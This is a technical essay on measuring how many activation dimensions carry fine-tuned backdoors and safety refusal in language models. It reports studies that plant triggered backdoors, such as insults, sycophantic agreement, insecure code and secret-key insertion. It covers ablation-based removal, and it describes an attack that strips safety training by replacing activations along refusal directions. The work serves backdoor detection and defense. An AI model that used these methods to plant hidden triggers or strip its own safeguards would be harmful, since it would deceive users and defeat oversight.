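# Measuring how many dimensions carry a fine-tuned conditional behavior in a language model

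## What it means to count the dimensions of a behavior

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, can make the model act differently when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. This is a conditional behavior. It is called a backdoor if someone plants it on purpose and ties it to a trigger that other users do not know about. While a model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long vectors of numbers, called activations. Researchers have tried to count how many independent directions in those vectors a conditional behavior occupies. Published counts range from one to about twenty, even for a single kind of behavior, partly because researchers use the word "rank" for several different quantities.

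Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, built a typical backdoor in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight chat model from Google. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with answers. Half of the prompts contained a trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic", each with the answer "You are stupid!". The other half were clean, meaning without the trigger, and had ordinary answers. The researchers then tested the model on 200 triggered prompts and 200 clean ones. The planted reply appeared on 100% of the triggered prompts (the attack success rate) and on five, or 2.5%, of the clean ones. The count of five may be slightly too high, because the scoring matches keywords, and one of them is the everyday word "negative".

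The planted behavior can vary with the prompt instead of being a fixed sentence. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user's suggestion when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%, while the model still answers about 88% of clean prompts correctly, so its owner would not notice the backdoor.

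Apart from planted backdoors, most published counts concern refusal. Safety training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests and answer the rest, so refusal is a conditional behavior whose trigger is the harmfulness of the request. Refusal is harder to isolate than a backdoor because removing the harm changes the request, whereas an experimenter can delete a trigger like "BadMagic" and keep the rest of the prompt. Studies of refusal therefore usually compare a set of harmful prompts with a separate set of harmless ones. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, agree for refusals that come from safety training, but found that even five directions did not give reliable control when the prompt told the model to refuse everything.

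### Directions, subspaces and the trigger difference

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps one vector at each token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds two things to it:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector h has 4,096 entries. A site is the layer and token position, or set of layers and positions, where an experimenter measures or changes h.

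A direction is a vector r of length one, and the component of h along r is rᵀh. A k-dimensional subspace has an orthonormal basis of k perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix P with PᵀP = I. The projector PPᵀ gives the part of h inside the subspace, PPᵀh, and the part outside is h − PPᵀh. Rotating the basis within the subspace leaves PPᵀ unchanged, so we can count dimensions without interpreting each column individually.

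Now run the model on a prompt x and on the same prompt with the trigger inserted, x′. The trigger difference at a site is

δ(x) = h(x′) − h(x)

Inserting a trigger lengthens the prompt and shifts the positions after it, so the experimenter has to match positions by role, for example the last token of each prompt. Kim and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the response instead. The difference in means is the average of δ(x) over n prompts:

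m = (1/n) Σ δ(xᵢ) = (mean triggered activation) − (mean clean activation)

Dividing m by its length gives a direction. For refusal there are no pairs, so only the right-hand form is available. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to activations at a fixed token position, subtracting the average for benign prompts from the average for prompts that call for refusal.

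Directional ablation removes the component along a chosen direction, or along every direction of a subspace:

h ← h − r rᵀh, or for k directions h ← (I − PPᵀ)h

The opposite experiment is subspace patching. It takes the component from another run, with activation h′, and puts it in place of the present one:

h ← h + PPᵀ(h′ − h)

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that neither ablation nor patching has a strength setting, because ablation removes exactly what is there and patching installs exactly the value from the other run. A common alternative is to add a multiple αr, which lets the experimenter increase α until it has an effect. Wang and colleagues tested sufficiency this way, tuning α on separate prompts, so their result does not quite show what copying the value would do.

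Ablation sets the component to zero, which may not be its value on clean prompts. Kim and colleagues addressed this by first making their backdoor direction perpendicular to the mean clean activation. The average clean component is then zero, so ablation sets a triggered activation's component to the clean average.

### Three numbers called the rank

The spectral rank counts the directions in which the trigger moves the model's activations. It is the smallest number of directions that hold a chosen share, often 95%, of the total squared length of the trigger differences from many prompts, and it can be read from the singular values of the matrix of those differences. The necessity rank is the smallest k for which ablating some k-dimensional subspace in triggered runs lowers the behavior to a stated rate. The sufficiency rank is the smallest k for which patching some k-dimensional subspace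 from triggered runs into clean runs raises the behavior to a stated rate. Both are mediating ranks, which count the directions that carry the behavior according to a stated test. The spectral rank involves no such test, because it can be computed without looking at what the model writes.

A toy example shows how the three counts can differ. Suppose a site has two coordinates, both zero on every clean prompt. The trigger raises the first to 1 on half of the prompts and the second to 1 on the other half, and the planted reply appears whenever either coordinate exceeds a cutoff. The spectral rank is two.

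With a cutoff of 0.6, ablating the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5). No coordinate then exceeds 0.6, so the reply disappears on every prompt and the necessity rank is one. Copying the diagonal into a clean run produces (0.5, 0.5), which is below the cutoff. No other single direction works for both halves of the prompts, so the sufficiency rank is two.

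If the cutoff is 0.4, the two numbers swap. Copying the diagonal is now enough to produce the reply on every prompt. But ablating any single direction leaves at least half of the prompts with a coordinate of 0.5 or more, so stopping the reply takes two. A behavior that needs only a small part of its signal is therefore easy to start and hard to stop, and the reverse is true of one that needs nearly all of its signal.

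The spectral rank can be larger than either of the others, because the trigger may move directions that no later layer uses in choosing the reply. Some of these directions might only encode which words the prompt contains. The spectral rank can also miss the directions that do affect the reply. For example, we can add a third coordinate to the toy case that no later layer uses. The trigger moves it by 5, up on half of the prompts of each kind and down on the other half. This coordinate then accounts for 25/26 of the squared movement, so the spectral rank at the 95% threshold is one, and ablating that one direction does not change the reply.

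The full spectral rank counts every direction that the trigger moves, however slightly. When P spans all the trigger differences, PPᵀ(h′ − h) equals h′ − h, so patching the subspace replaces the clean run's activation with the entire triggered activation, which is called whole-state patching. Wherever whole-state patching starts the behavior, the sufficiency rank therefore cannot exceed the full spectral rank. It can exceed the 95% spectral rank, since the behavior may depend on the 5% left out.

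In measurements of safety refusal, the spectral count is sometimes larger than the necessity count and sometimes smaller. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions on the same harmful prompts, so the measured shift is a difference between two models rather than a trigger difference. In Gemma-2-9B-it, about 17 directions accounted for 95% of the shift, but ablating one was enough to stop refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 12 directions accounted for 95% of the shift, but refusals collapsed only when Nakamura ablated 20 directions over a wide band of layers.

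A necessity rank of one is weak evidence that a behavior is one-dimensional. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how models represent whether an answer is correct (not a fine-tuned behavior), explains why. When a linear rule predicts a yes-or-no property from the activations, theory guarantees that erasing one direction can defeat the rule, whether the underlying mechanism has one dimension or eight.

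### Why the number needs a site, a metric and a threshold

These ranks have values only once the experimenter states where, how and how strictly to measure them. Attention gives later positions access to the trigger's own tokens, so ablating k directions at a single position in a single layer may fail for every k, because the information also arrives by another path. In that case, the necessity rank at that site does not exist. Counting across several layers is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction largely captures a backdoor, but they remove a separately estimated direction in each of layers 12 to 34, or 23 vectors in total. One direction per layer is a weaker claim than one direction overall, and readers can easily mistake the first for the second.

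The metric matters because ablation can stop a behavior by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues count an ablation as successful only if the response is coherent and no longer refuses, as judged by another language model. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablating three or five directions began to hurt coherence, and the score fell as the number of directions rose. A metric based only on refusals could have scored the same incoherent answers as successes.

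The necessity rank also depends on the threshold for leftover behavior, the rate at which the behavior still appears after an intervention. In the toy case with its cutoff at 0.4, ablating the first coordinate stops the behavior on exactly half of the prompts. An experimenter who accepts 50% leftover behavior will report a necessity rank of one, and anyone stricter will report two. Real models also show some of the behavior without the trigger. By the keyword test, the BadMagic model gave the planted reply on 2.5% of clean prompts, so a threshold of 1% would require triggered prompts to produce the reply less often than clean prompts do. Some definitions contain no numerical threshold. Wang and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensional if control improves up to t directions and levels off afterwards, but this definition doesn't specify how small further improvements must be to count as leveling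 off.

Nearly every published figure is also limited by the choice of subspaces. The definitions refer to the smallest k over all possible subspaces, but an experiment can try only a few. Wang and colleagues built theirs with three standard methods and tested one, two, three and five dimensions. If a subspace of dimension k succeeds, the true rank is at most k under that test, but if the subspaces tried at k all fail, an untried one might still succeed. Wollschläger and colleagues show how much the choice matters for refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). In Gemma 2 2B, they ablated a growing set of directions selected to act independently of one another, and needed four to do better than the single difference in means.

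### What the count decides

The number of dimensions matters in practice because it determines whether one small edit can remove the behavior. Each layer adds to the residual stream through two output matrices, one for attention and one for the MLP. Replacing such a matrix W with W − r rᵀW, where r is a unit vector, stops it from adding anything along r. The edit is permanent and needs no further training. If removing one direction per layer is enough to stop a backdoor, this edit will work. If the backdoor needs twenty, the edit has to remove all twenty, and each may also serve some purpose that the owner wants to keep. Removing even one direction can damage other behavior. When Kim and colleagues removed the BadMagic direction with no further precautions, the model's rate of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points, which they attribute to an overlap between the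 backdoor direction and the directions behind refusal.

With refusal, by contrast, a low count helps someone who wants to strip the safety training out of an open-weight model. Nakamura describes an attack in which someone with access to the activations and the base model replaces the part of each activation that lies in the top k directions with the corresponding part of the base model's activation. This removes 95% of the shift from safety training. Comparing the two models under different prompt formats inflates k two- to fourfold, which makes the attack look harder than it is.

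## Counting from the spectrum of activation differences

The spectral rank is the easiest of these counts to compute because it requires only recorded activations and a standard matrix decomposition. But the same recordings can give a count of two or forty-six, depending on how the experimenter summarizes them.

### From prompt pairs to singular values

Running the model on n prompts and a triggered copy of each gives n pairs of activations at one site. The difference between the two activations in a pair is the trigger difference, a vector with d entries. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the n × d difference matrix D.

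The two copies should differ only in the trigger. This is hard to arrange when the site covers the model's response, because a backdoored model answers the two copies differently, and the difference in text itself changes the activations. Kim and colleagues had this problem with a backdoor that makes the model refuse. In a Qwen model, the backdoor direction overlapped heavily with the directions for refusing in general (0.73, where 1 is complete overlap). They therefore generated one response for each of their 100 pairs, using the clean prompt, and placed it after both copies before recording.

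The singular value decomposition writes D as a product of three matrices:

D = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular directions of length one in activation space. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and each one measures how far the trigger moves the activations along its direction, over all prompts together:

σⱼ² = Σᵢ (vⱼᵀδ(xᵢ))²

v₁ is the direction with the most squared movement, v₂ has the most among directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The squared movements along these directions make up the spectrum, and they add up to the total squared length of all the trigger differences. The subspace spanned by v₁ to v_k holds at least as large a share of that total as any other k-dimensional subspace, so the spectrum is enough to compute the spectral rank.

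Refusal has no natural pairs, so researchers build the matrix differently. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) subtracts the average activation over a set of benign prompts from the activation on each harmful prompt. The average row is still the difference in means, but each row also keeps what is specific to its prompt, such as the topic and wording. Subtracting a paired prompt would have cancelled much of that, so a spectral count for refusal is not directly comparable with one for a backdoor.

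### What centering removes

Principal component analysis, the usual form of this decomposition in statistics, first subtracts the average row from every row. Here the average row is the difference in means, m. The total squared length splits into two parts:

Σ |δ(xᵢ)|² = n|m|² + Σ |δ(xᵢ) − m|²

Centering removes the part of the activation difference that is the same on every prompt. If the trigger adds exactly the same vector on every prompt, the centered matrix contains only zeros. The spectral rank then drops from one to zero, even though the behavior may depend entirely on that vector.

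In a less extreme case, suppose the trigger adds a vector of length 1 along one direction on every prompt. It also shifts the activations independently along ten other directions, by amounts that average zero over the prompts and have a mean square of 0.01 in each direction. Without centering, the first direction accounts for 1/1.1, or 91%, of the total mean square, so it alone is enough to reach 80%. Centering removes the first direction and leaves the ten small, equal ones, eight of which are needed to reach 80%.

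Both numbers are correct. The uncentered spectrum describes how the trigger moves activations away from their clean values, while the centered one describes how that movement varies between prompts, which is rarely what someone wants to know about a planted behavior. Labunets uses uncentered matrices to measure how concentrated the movement is. To compare subspaces, Labunets centers the matrices and defines the refusal subspace as the mean shift plus the span of the centered rows.

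Keeping the mean also has a drawback, because the mean contains the effects of everything all the triggered prompts share, including the trigger's own words and the extra prompt length.

### Turning a spectrum into one number

Write λⱼ for σⱼ². Researchers use several summaries:

- Stable rank = (Σ λⱼ) / λ₁
- Participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²
- Variance cut-off at a share q = the spectral rank for that share, or the smallest k with λ₁ + … + λ_k ≥ q Σ λⱼ

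Suppose a single matrix has a spectrum of 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, which adds up to 100. Its stable rank is 100/50 = 2. The squares of the five numbers add up to 3,550, so its participation ratio is 100²/3,550, or about 2.8. The running totals are 50, 80, 90, 95 and 100, so it takes two directions to reach 80% of the total and four to reach 95%.

The disagreement grows when the spectrum has a long tail, as in the second row below, where one value of 50 is followed by fifty values of 1.

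| Spectrum | Stable rank | Participation ratio | 80% cut-off | 95% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10, 5, 5 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 50, then fifty 1s | 2 | 3.9 | 31 | 46 |

The stable rank depends only on the largest value and the total, so it is the same for both spectra. The participation ratio partly reflects how the rest is distributed, but it always lies between the stable rank and its square. When there are many small directions, the 95% cut-off mostly counts those. The stable rank and participation ratio need not be whole numbers, and a stable rank of 2 does not mean that two directions are enough for any particular purpose.

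### The noise floor

Experimenters usually have far fewer prompts than the activations have dimensions. A matrix with n rows has at most n nonzero singular values (n − 1 after centering), so 25 prompts can yield at most 25 directions. More seriously, irrelevant variation between prompts spreads over nearly all the available directions and looks like a high-dimensional effect.

Suppose D contains nothing but independent random numbers with standard deviation s. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, nearly all its singular values then lie between

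s(√d − √n) and s(√d + √n)

With 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the singular values of pure noise range from about 54s to 74s, where s is the standard deviation of each entry. Because these values are so similar, pure noise has a stable rank of about 75, and it takes more than 90 directions to capture 95% of the variance.

If the trigger also has a real one-dimensional effect, a constant shift on every prompt that is as long as a typical row of noise (64s), the top direction holds about half of the total. The stable rank is then close to 2, but the 95% cut-off is still nearly 90 because it mostly reflects the number of prompts.

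The upper end of the range, s(√d + √n), can serve as a noise floor. The experimenter estimates s and counts only the singular values above the floor. In the example, only one value is above it. This method assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate. If activations vary much more along some directions than others, ordinary variation can exceed the floor and inflate the count.

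The experimenter can also set a floor without that assumption by using harmless phrases. The experimenter picks several phrases that are as long as the trigger but that fine-tuning never tied to any behavior, inserts each at the same place in the same prompts, and computes the singular values of each resulting difference matrix. These show how large the values get when no planted behavior is involved, and the experimenter counts only the singular values of D above that level. This floor can be too high because any phrase changes the activations through its own meaning, so a direction that carries the behavior weakly may fall below it.

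A harmless phrase is a better control the closer it is to the trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write code with a security hole when the context mentions "2024" and safe code when it mentions "2023". Swapping one year for the other preserves the prompt's length and nearly all of its meaning. Because this model has a trained response to both years, a noise floor would have to come from swapping other years, such as 2021 for 2022.

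### Separating the phrase from the fine-tuning

A substitute phrase cannot show what the trigger's own words do. For that, the experimenter can run the same triggered and clean prompts through a second model that never had the backdoor. This gives four conditions: clean or poisoned model, with or without the trigger. The clean model's trigger difference is the ordinary effect of reading the phrase, and subtracting it leaves what the poisoning added:

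[h_poisoned(x′) − h_poisoned(x)] − [h_clean(x′) − h_clean(x)]

This double difference is called the interaction. The interactions for n prompts can replace the plain trigger differences as the rows of the matrix, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-condition design to planted backdoors, but measured the model's output scores instead of a spectrum. In one set of tests, Gemma-2-9B-IT sorted news articles by topic, and an attacker had poisoned it to choose a wrong topic when a trigger appeared. The measure was the margin between the scores of the attacker's topic and the correct one. With a phrase as the trigger, the trigger alone raised this margin by 0.5 in the clean model, and poisoning alone raised it by 0.0 on clean prompts. Together they raised it by 18.7, so the interaction accounted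 for 18.2, or 97% of the total. The interaction's share was 87% when the trigger was a rare token and 89% when it was a sentence style.

These percentages apply to the output. Inside the model, the phrase may change activations substantially without affecting the choice of topic, so a spectrum of plain trigger differences can still contain many directions that reflect the phrase itself.

Zeng and colleagues also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large learned dictionary. The table gives the average strength of four features that contributed to the wrong answer, and two differences calculated from those averages.

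| Pattern of the feature | Clean model, clean prompt | Clean model, triggered | Poisoned model, clean prompt | Poisoned model, triggered | Trigger difference in poisoned model | Poisoned minus clean model, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −13.0 | −14.9 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 24.2 | 26.8 |
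| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 7.0 |

Poisoning raised the weight-modified feature from 2.8 to more than 9 whether or not the trigger was present. It almost vanishes from the trigger difference, although it pushes the model toward the attacker's answer. A count from trigger differences would leave it out. How much this matters depends on the attack. Among the 60 features that contributed most, between 1 and 9 had this pattern when the attacker gave triggered examples a false label. When the attacker only added the trigger to examples that already had the target label, the number was between 8 and 18. (These numbers are not dimensions, because features in such a dictionary are not perpendicular to one another.)

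### Differences between the fine-tuned model and its base

Another way to include such changes is to subtract one model's activations from the other's on the same prompt, as Nakamura did for safety training. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does this with a clean base model and its backdoored version on triggered prompts. Since both models receive the same input, any difference must come from the weights.

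The price is that the difference also contains everything else that fine-tuning changed. On a triggered prompt, it splits as follows:

h_tuned(x′) − h_base(x′) = [h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)] + interaction

The bracketed term is the change on the clean prompt, which has nothing to do with the trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this kind of change can be large and easy to interpret. They studied 33 models without backdoors, each fine-tuned on one narrow theme, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the activation differences in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.

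These averages were enough to reveal what the model had learned. When the researchers added a scaled copy of one of them to the fine-tuned model's activations during ordinary chats, the model wrote text resembling its training data. They gave the results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without these results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

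Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, while the Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting unrelated text. As a control, they replaced components along differences between the model's own activations at two random tokens, which usually had an effect close to zero. Using random directions as the control would have made the result look stronger than it is, because later layers may hardly respond to a randomly drawn vector.

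A shift that appears on all text complicates counting a backdoor's dimensions. It cancels in the trigger difference, but it could easily be the leading direction in a spectrum of fine-tuned-minus-base differences. Its size depends on the training data. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten on the theme weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the theme. The clean examples in a backdoor's training set may also weaken the shift.

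### Spectra measured for refusal

The measured spectra for refusal are often very concentrated. Labunets studied OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small chat model with 2,048 dimensions. On sets of 60 harmful prompts, the difference matrices had stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

Labunets traces this to the way refusals begin in the training data, often with the same few words. Training changes activations in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For the first token r of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer is

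g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector of token r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions p. If every refusal opens with "I", every gradient contains the same −w_r, so training tends to push the activations for all harmful prompts the same way. Different openings push in different directions. A matrix that records only which token opens each refusal has a stable rank of 1/f, where f is the share of the most common opening. This is 1 when all refusals begin alike and 16 when sixteen openings are equally common.

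Labunets first tested the idea without any training, by selecting nine sets of 80 prompts that the model already refused. The reference refusals in each set had between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had higher stable ranks in the middle and late layers, and ablating their difference in means reduced refusals slightly less. But the sets contained different prompts, so a wider range of topics may have contributed to the result.

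A second experiment kept the prompts fixed. Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in equal proportions. The main comparison used the first checkpoint at which each copy refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was again higher and ablation removed fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 (22 questions) with eight openings and 0.375 (15 questions) with sixteen.

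So the variety of openings affects the spectrum, at least in this model. It is less certain that the higher stable rank protects against ablation, because changing the openings could affect stable rank and resistance to ablation separately. The difference of seven questions is also small, and Labunets estimated each direction from the same questions used to test it.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, counted components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for correct refusal of harmful requests and for over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless task, such as identifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", because its content sounds dangerous. At layer 11, the first component accounted for 31% of the variance for harmful requests and 23% for over-refusal. Reaching 80% took 8 components for harmful requests and 11 for over-refusal. Maskey and colleagues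 conclude that over-refusal occupies a higher-dimensional subspace.

The component counts are weak support for this because they come from 25 harmful requests and 48 over-refusals, and a larger sample tends to need more components whatever the behavior. Even with pure noise, the count would roughly double between samples of these sizes. Counting components in a random 25 of the 48 over-refusals would have made the comparison fairer. The counts are also based on the variance of activations within each group, not of their differences from activations on prompts that the model answered. That variance includes variation in the prompts' topics and leaves out the average shift between refusing and answering.

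Maskey and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing refusal directions across tasks with a larger set of 3,725 prompts. In Llama, the single best direction captured 80% of the set of directions for harmful requests, but only 47% of the set for over-refusal. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (79% against 75%) and Gemma-3-4B (74% against 67%). The evidence that over-refusal needs more dimensions is therefore fairly strong for Llama but weak for the other two models.

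### Movement and causal use

A large singular value means that activations move far along a direction, but not necessarily that the movement affects the behavior, as the toy case with an unused third coordinate showed. The count can mislead even when later layers use every direction, if they respond to some far more strongly than to others. In the spectrum 50, 30, 10, 5, 5, suppose the next layer responds ten times as strongly to the fifth direction as to the first. The squared effect of the fifth direction is then 100 × 5 = 500, compared with 50 for the first, yet the 95% cut-off discards the fifth. Identifying the directions that matter requires an intervention, such as removing the top singular directions and checking whether the behavior stops.

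Maskey and colleagues needed eight components to cover 80% of the variance for harmful requests, but ablating just the difference-in-means direction cut the refusal rate on such requests from 68% to 20%. Labunets compared checkpoints of one OLMo model from several stages of training. The refusal direction and the stable rank stayed nearly the same from the first stage of instruction training onward, but ablating the direction removed far fewer refusals at that first stage than at later ones.

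## Counting by removing directions until the behavior stops

An experimenter can find out which directions a behavior depends on by removing them one at a time until the behavior stops. This is called iterative ablation, and the number of directions removed is an upper bound on the necessity rank.

The experimenter first chooses a site, a way to score the behavior and a tolerable rate of leftover behavior, such as 5%. One set of prompts serves to estimate directions and another to test them. The steps are then:

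1. Run the model on triggered and clean prompts, and estimate a direction r₁ from the activations at the site. This is usually the difference in means.
2. Run the model on the triggered test prompts while ablating r₁, and measure how often the behavior still appears.
3. If the rate is at or below the threshold, stop and report the number of directions removed so far.
4. Otherwise, record the activations again with the ablation in place, estimate a new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, and return to step 2, ablating all of them.

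In step 4, recomputing the difference in means on the same prompts gives zero, because ablating it has already made the triggered and clean averages equal at that site. The experimenter needs another choice for the second direction, such as the top singular vector of the remaining trigger differences, or the average difference over only the prompts where the behavior persists.

### Choosing the next direction

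The simplest way to choose which directions to remove is to follow a fixed list, such as the singular vectors of the difference matrix in order of size. This requires only one set of recordings, but it ranks directions by how much the activations move along them instead of by their effect on the behavior. Re-estimating the directions after each removal accounts for what is left, but usually still ranks them by movement. A third option is to search for the direction whose removal most reduces the behavior.

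In the toy example, where the cutoff is 0.4 and no later layer uses the third coordinate, the choice affects the count. Stopping the reply on every prompt requires removing two directions.

Removing singular vectors in a fixed order takes three removals, because the first one removed is the useless third coordinate. Re-estimating the direction after each removal also takes three. The first estimate is the difference in means, which lies along the diagonal of the first two coordinates because the third averages out. After that direction is removed, the reply still appears, and most of the remaining movement is along the third coordinate, so the second removal is wasted. Optimizing on the reply can find the correct count of two, because removing the third coordinate never improves the score.

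In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues optimize directions for refusal in this way. They start from a random vector r of length one and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

loss = L_ablate + 0.2 L_add + L_retain

L_ablate is low when the model answers harmful requests with r ablated. L_add is low when adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. L_retain measures how much ablating r changes the model's answers to harmless requests.

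Ablating the optimized direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, but did less damage. In Gemma 2 2B, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 55.8 to 51.4 when the optimized direction was ablated, and to 47.8 when the difference in means was. However, because optimization searches over thousands of adjustable numbers, it may find a direction that blocks the behavior without being part of how the model normally produces it.

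### The origins of the method in concept erasure

Iterative removal comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove one kind of information, such as gender, from a model's vectors. In 2020 Ravfogel and others introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector from the data, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the concept.

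INLP removes more directions than necessary. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved this for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). It happens because the best predictor of a concept usually doesn't point along the difference between the class averages. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, and within each class both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best predictor subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first to cancel their shared noise, so its weight vector is proportional to (1, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves the class averages 0.62 apart, so INLP needs another round. Removing the first coordinate instead would have made the averages equal in one step.

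Ravfogel and colleagues proposed R-LACE, which treats erasure as a game between two players. One player chooses k directions to remove so that a linear classifier's loss is as large as possible, and the other trains the best classifier on what remains. The researchers tested R-LACE and INLP on short biographies that the language model BERT had converted into vectors. A linear classifier could predict the subject's gender from these vectors with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one R-LACE direction reduced this to 52.5%, about what always guessing the more common gender would achieve. Removing one INLP direction reduced it only to 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 directions to match R-LACE. Removing that many lowered the accuracy of predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% for R-LACE.

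A year later, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a formula. For a two-valued label, where m is the difference in means, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula reduces to

x ← x − m · mᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

Directional ablation measures the component along a direction and subtracts it along the same direction. LEACE also subtracts along m, but it measures along Σ⁻¹m, which corrects for correlations between coordinates. LEACE changes the activations less on average than any other linear edit (allowing a constant shift) that erases the label.

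### Why one direction defeats every linear classifier

*LEACE* also contains a proof that linear classifiers fail exactly when the two classes have the same average activation. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = wᵀx + b, and training minimizes a loss that is convex in this score, such as the logistic loss. By convexity, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which is the score of its average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, μ, then the total loss is at least that of a classifier that gives every input the score f(μ), so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores its input. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the averages must be equal if no linear classifier can do better.

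With two classes, there is only one difference between averages, so ablating that one direction is always enough. With c classes, the differences span at most c − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. (The guarantee covers the loss but not the accuracy. Two classes with the same average can have differently shaped distributions, and a cutoff may then still classify most examples correctly.)

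The theorem holds for any two-valued label in any model, including whether a prompt contains the trigger. An experimenter who removes well-chosen directions until a linear classifier can no longer detect the trigger will therefore always need to remove exactly one, so the count is not evidence of how the model produces the planted behavior.

In the toy example, ablating the diagonal gives the triggered activations the same average as the clean ones, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction. Yet one coordinate is always at 0.5, above the cutoff of 0.4, so the planted reply still appears on every triggered prompt. Later layers of a transformer can also respond to information that linear classifiers miss, because those layers are not linear. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed the single gender direction from word vectors, linear classifiers did no better than guessing,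 but a small neural network still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy.

Conversely, a behavior can stop while the trigger remains easy to detect, if later layers use only some of the directions that reveal the trigger. We therefore have to check the model's output to count how many directions must be removed to stop the behavior.

### Removing planted backdoors

Kim and colleagues measured that output for six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. They combined three planted behaviors with two kinds of trigger, the word "BadMagic" and a sentence stating the current year. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights permanently instead of changing activations as the model runs. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the edit.

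| Planted behavior | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "You are stupid!" | Word | 100% → 3.0% | 100% → 2.0% |
| Reply "You are stupid!" | Year | 100% → 0.5% | 100% → 1.0% |
| Refuse a harmless request | Word | 100% → 0.0% | 97.5% → 11.5% |
| Refuse a harmless request | Year | 100% → 6.5% | 99.0% → 15.5% |
| Insert a secret key into code | Word | 98.5% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 0.0% |
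| Insert a secret key into code | Year | 98.5% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 0.0% |
| Mean | | 99.5% → 1.7% | 99.1% → 5.0% |

Some of the behavior left after the edit no longer depends on the trigger. The Gemma model with the insult and the word trigger scored 3.0% on both triggered and clean prompts. The planted refusals left in Qwen do still depend on the trigger, since the edited models gave them on at most 1.5% of clean prompts.

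Planted refusal is the hardest case because NEEDLE also tries to protect the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests. At each layer, it estimates a backdoor direction b and a four-dimensional refusal subspace with basis R. It then changes the output matrices to

W ← W − u bᵀW / |u|², where u = b − RRᵀb

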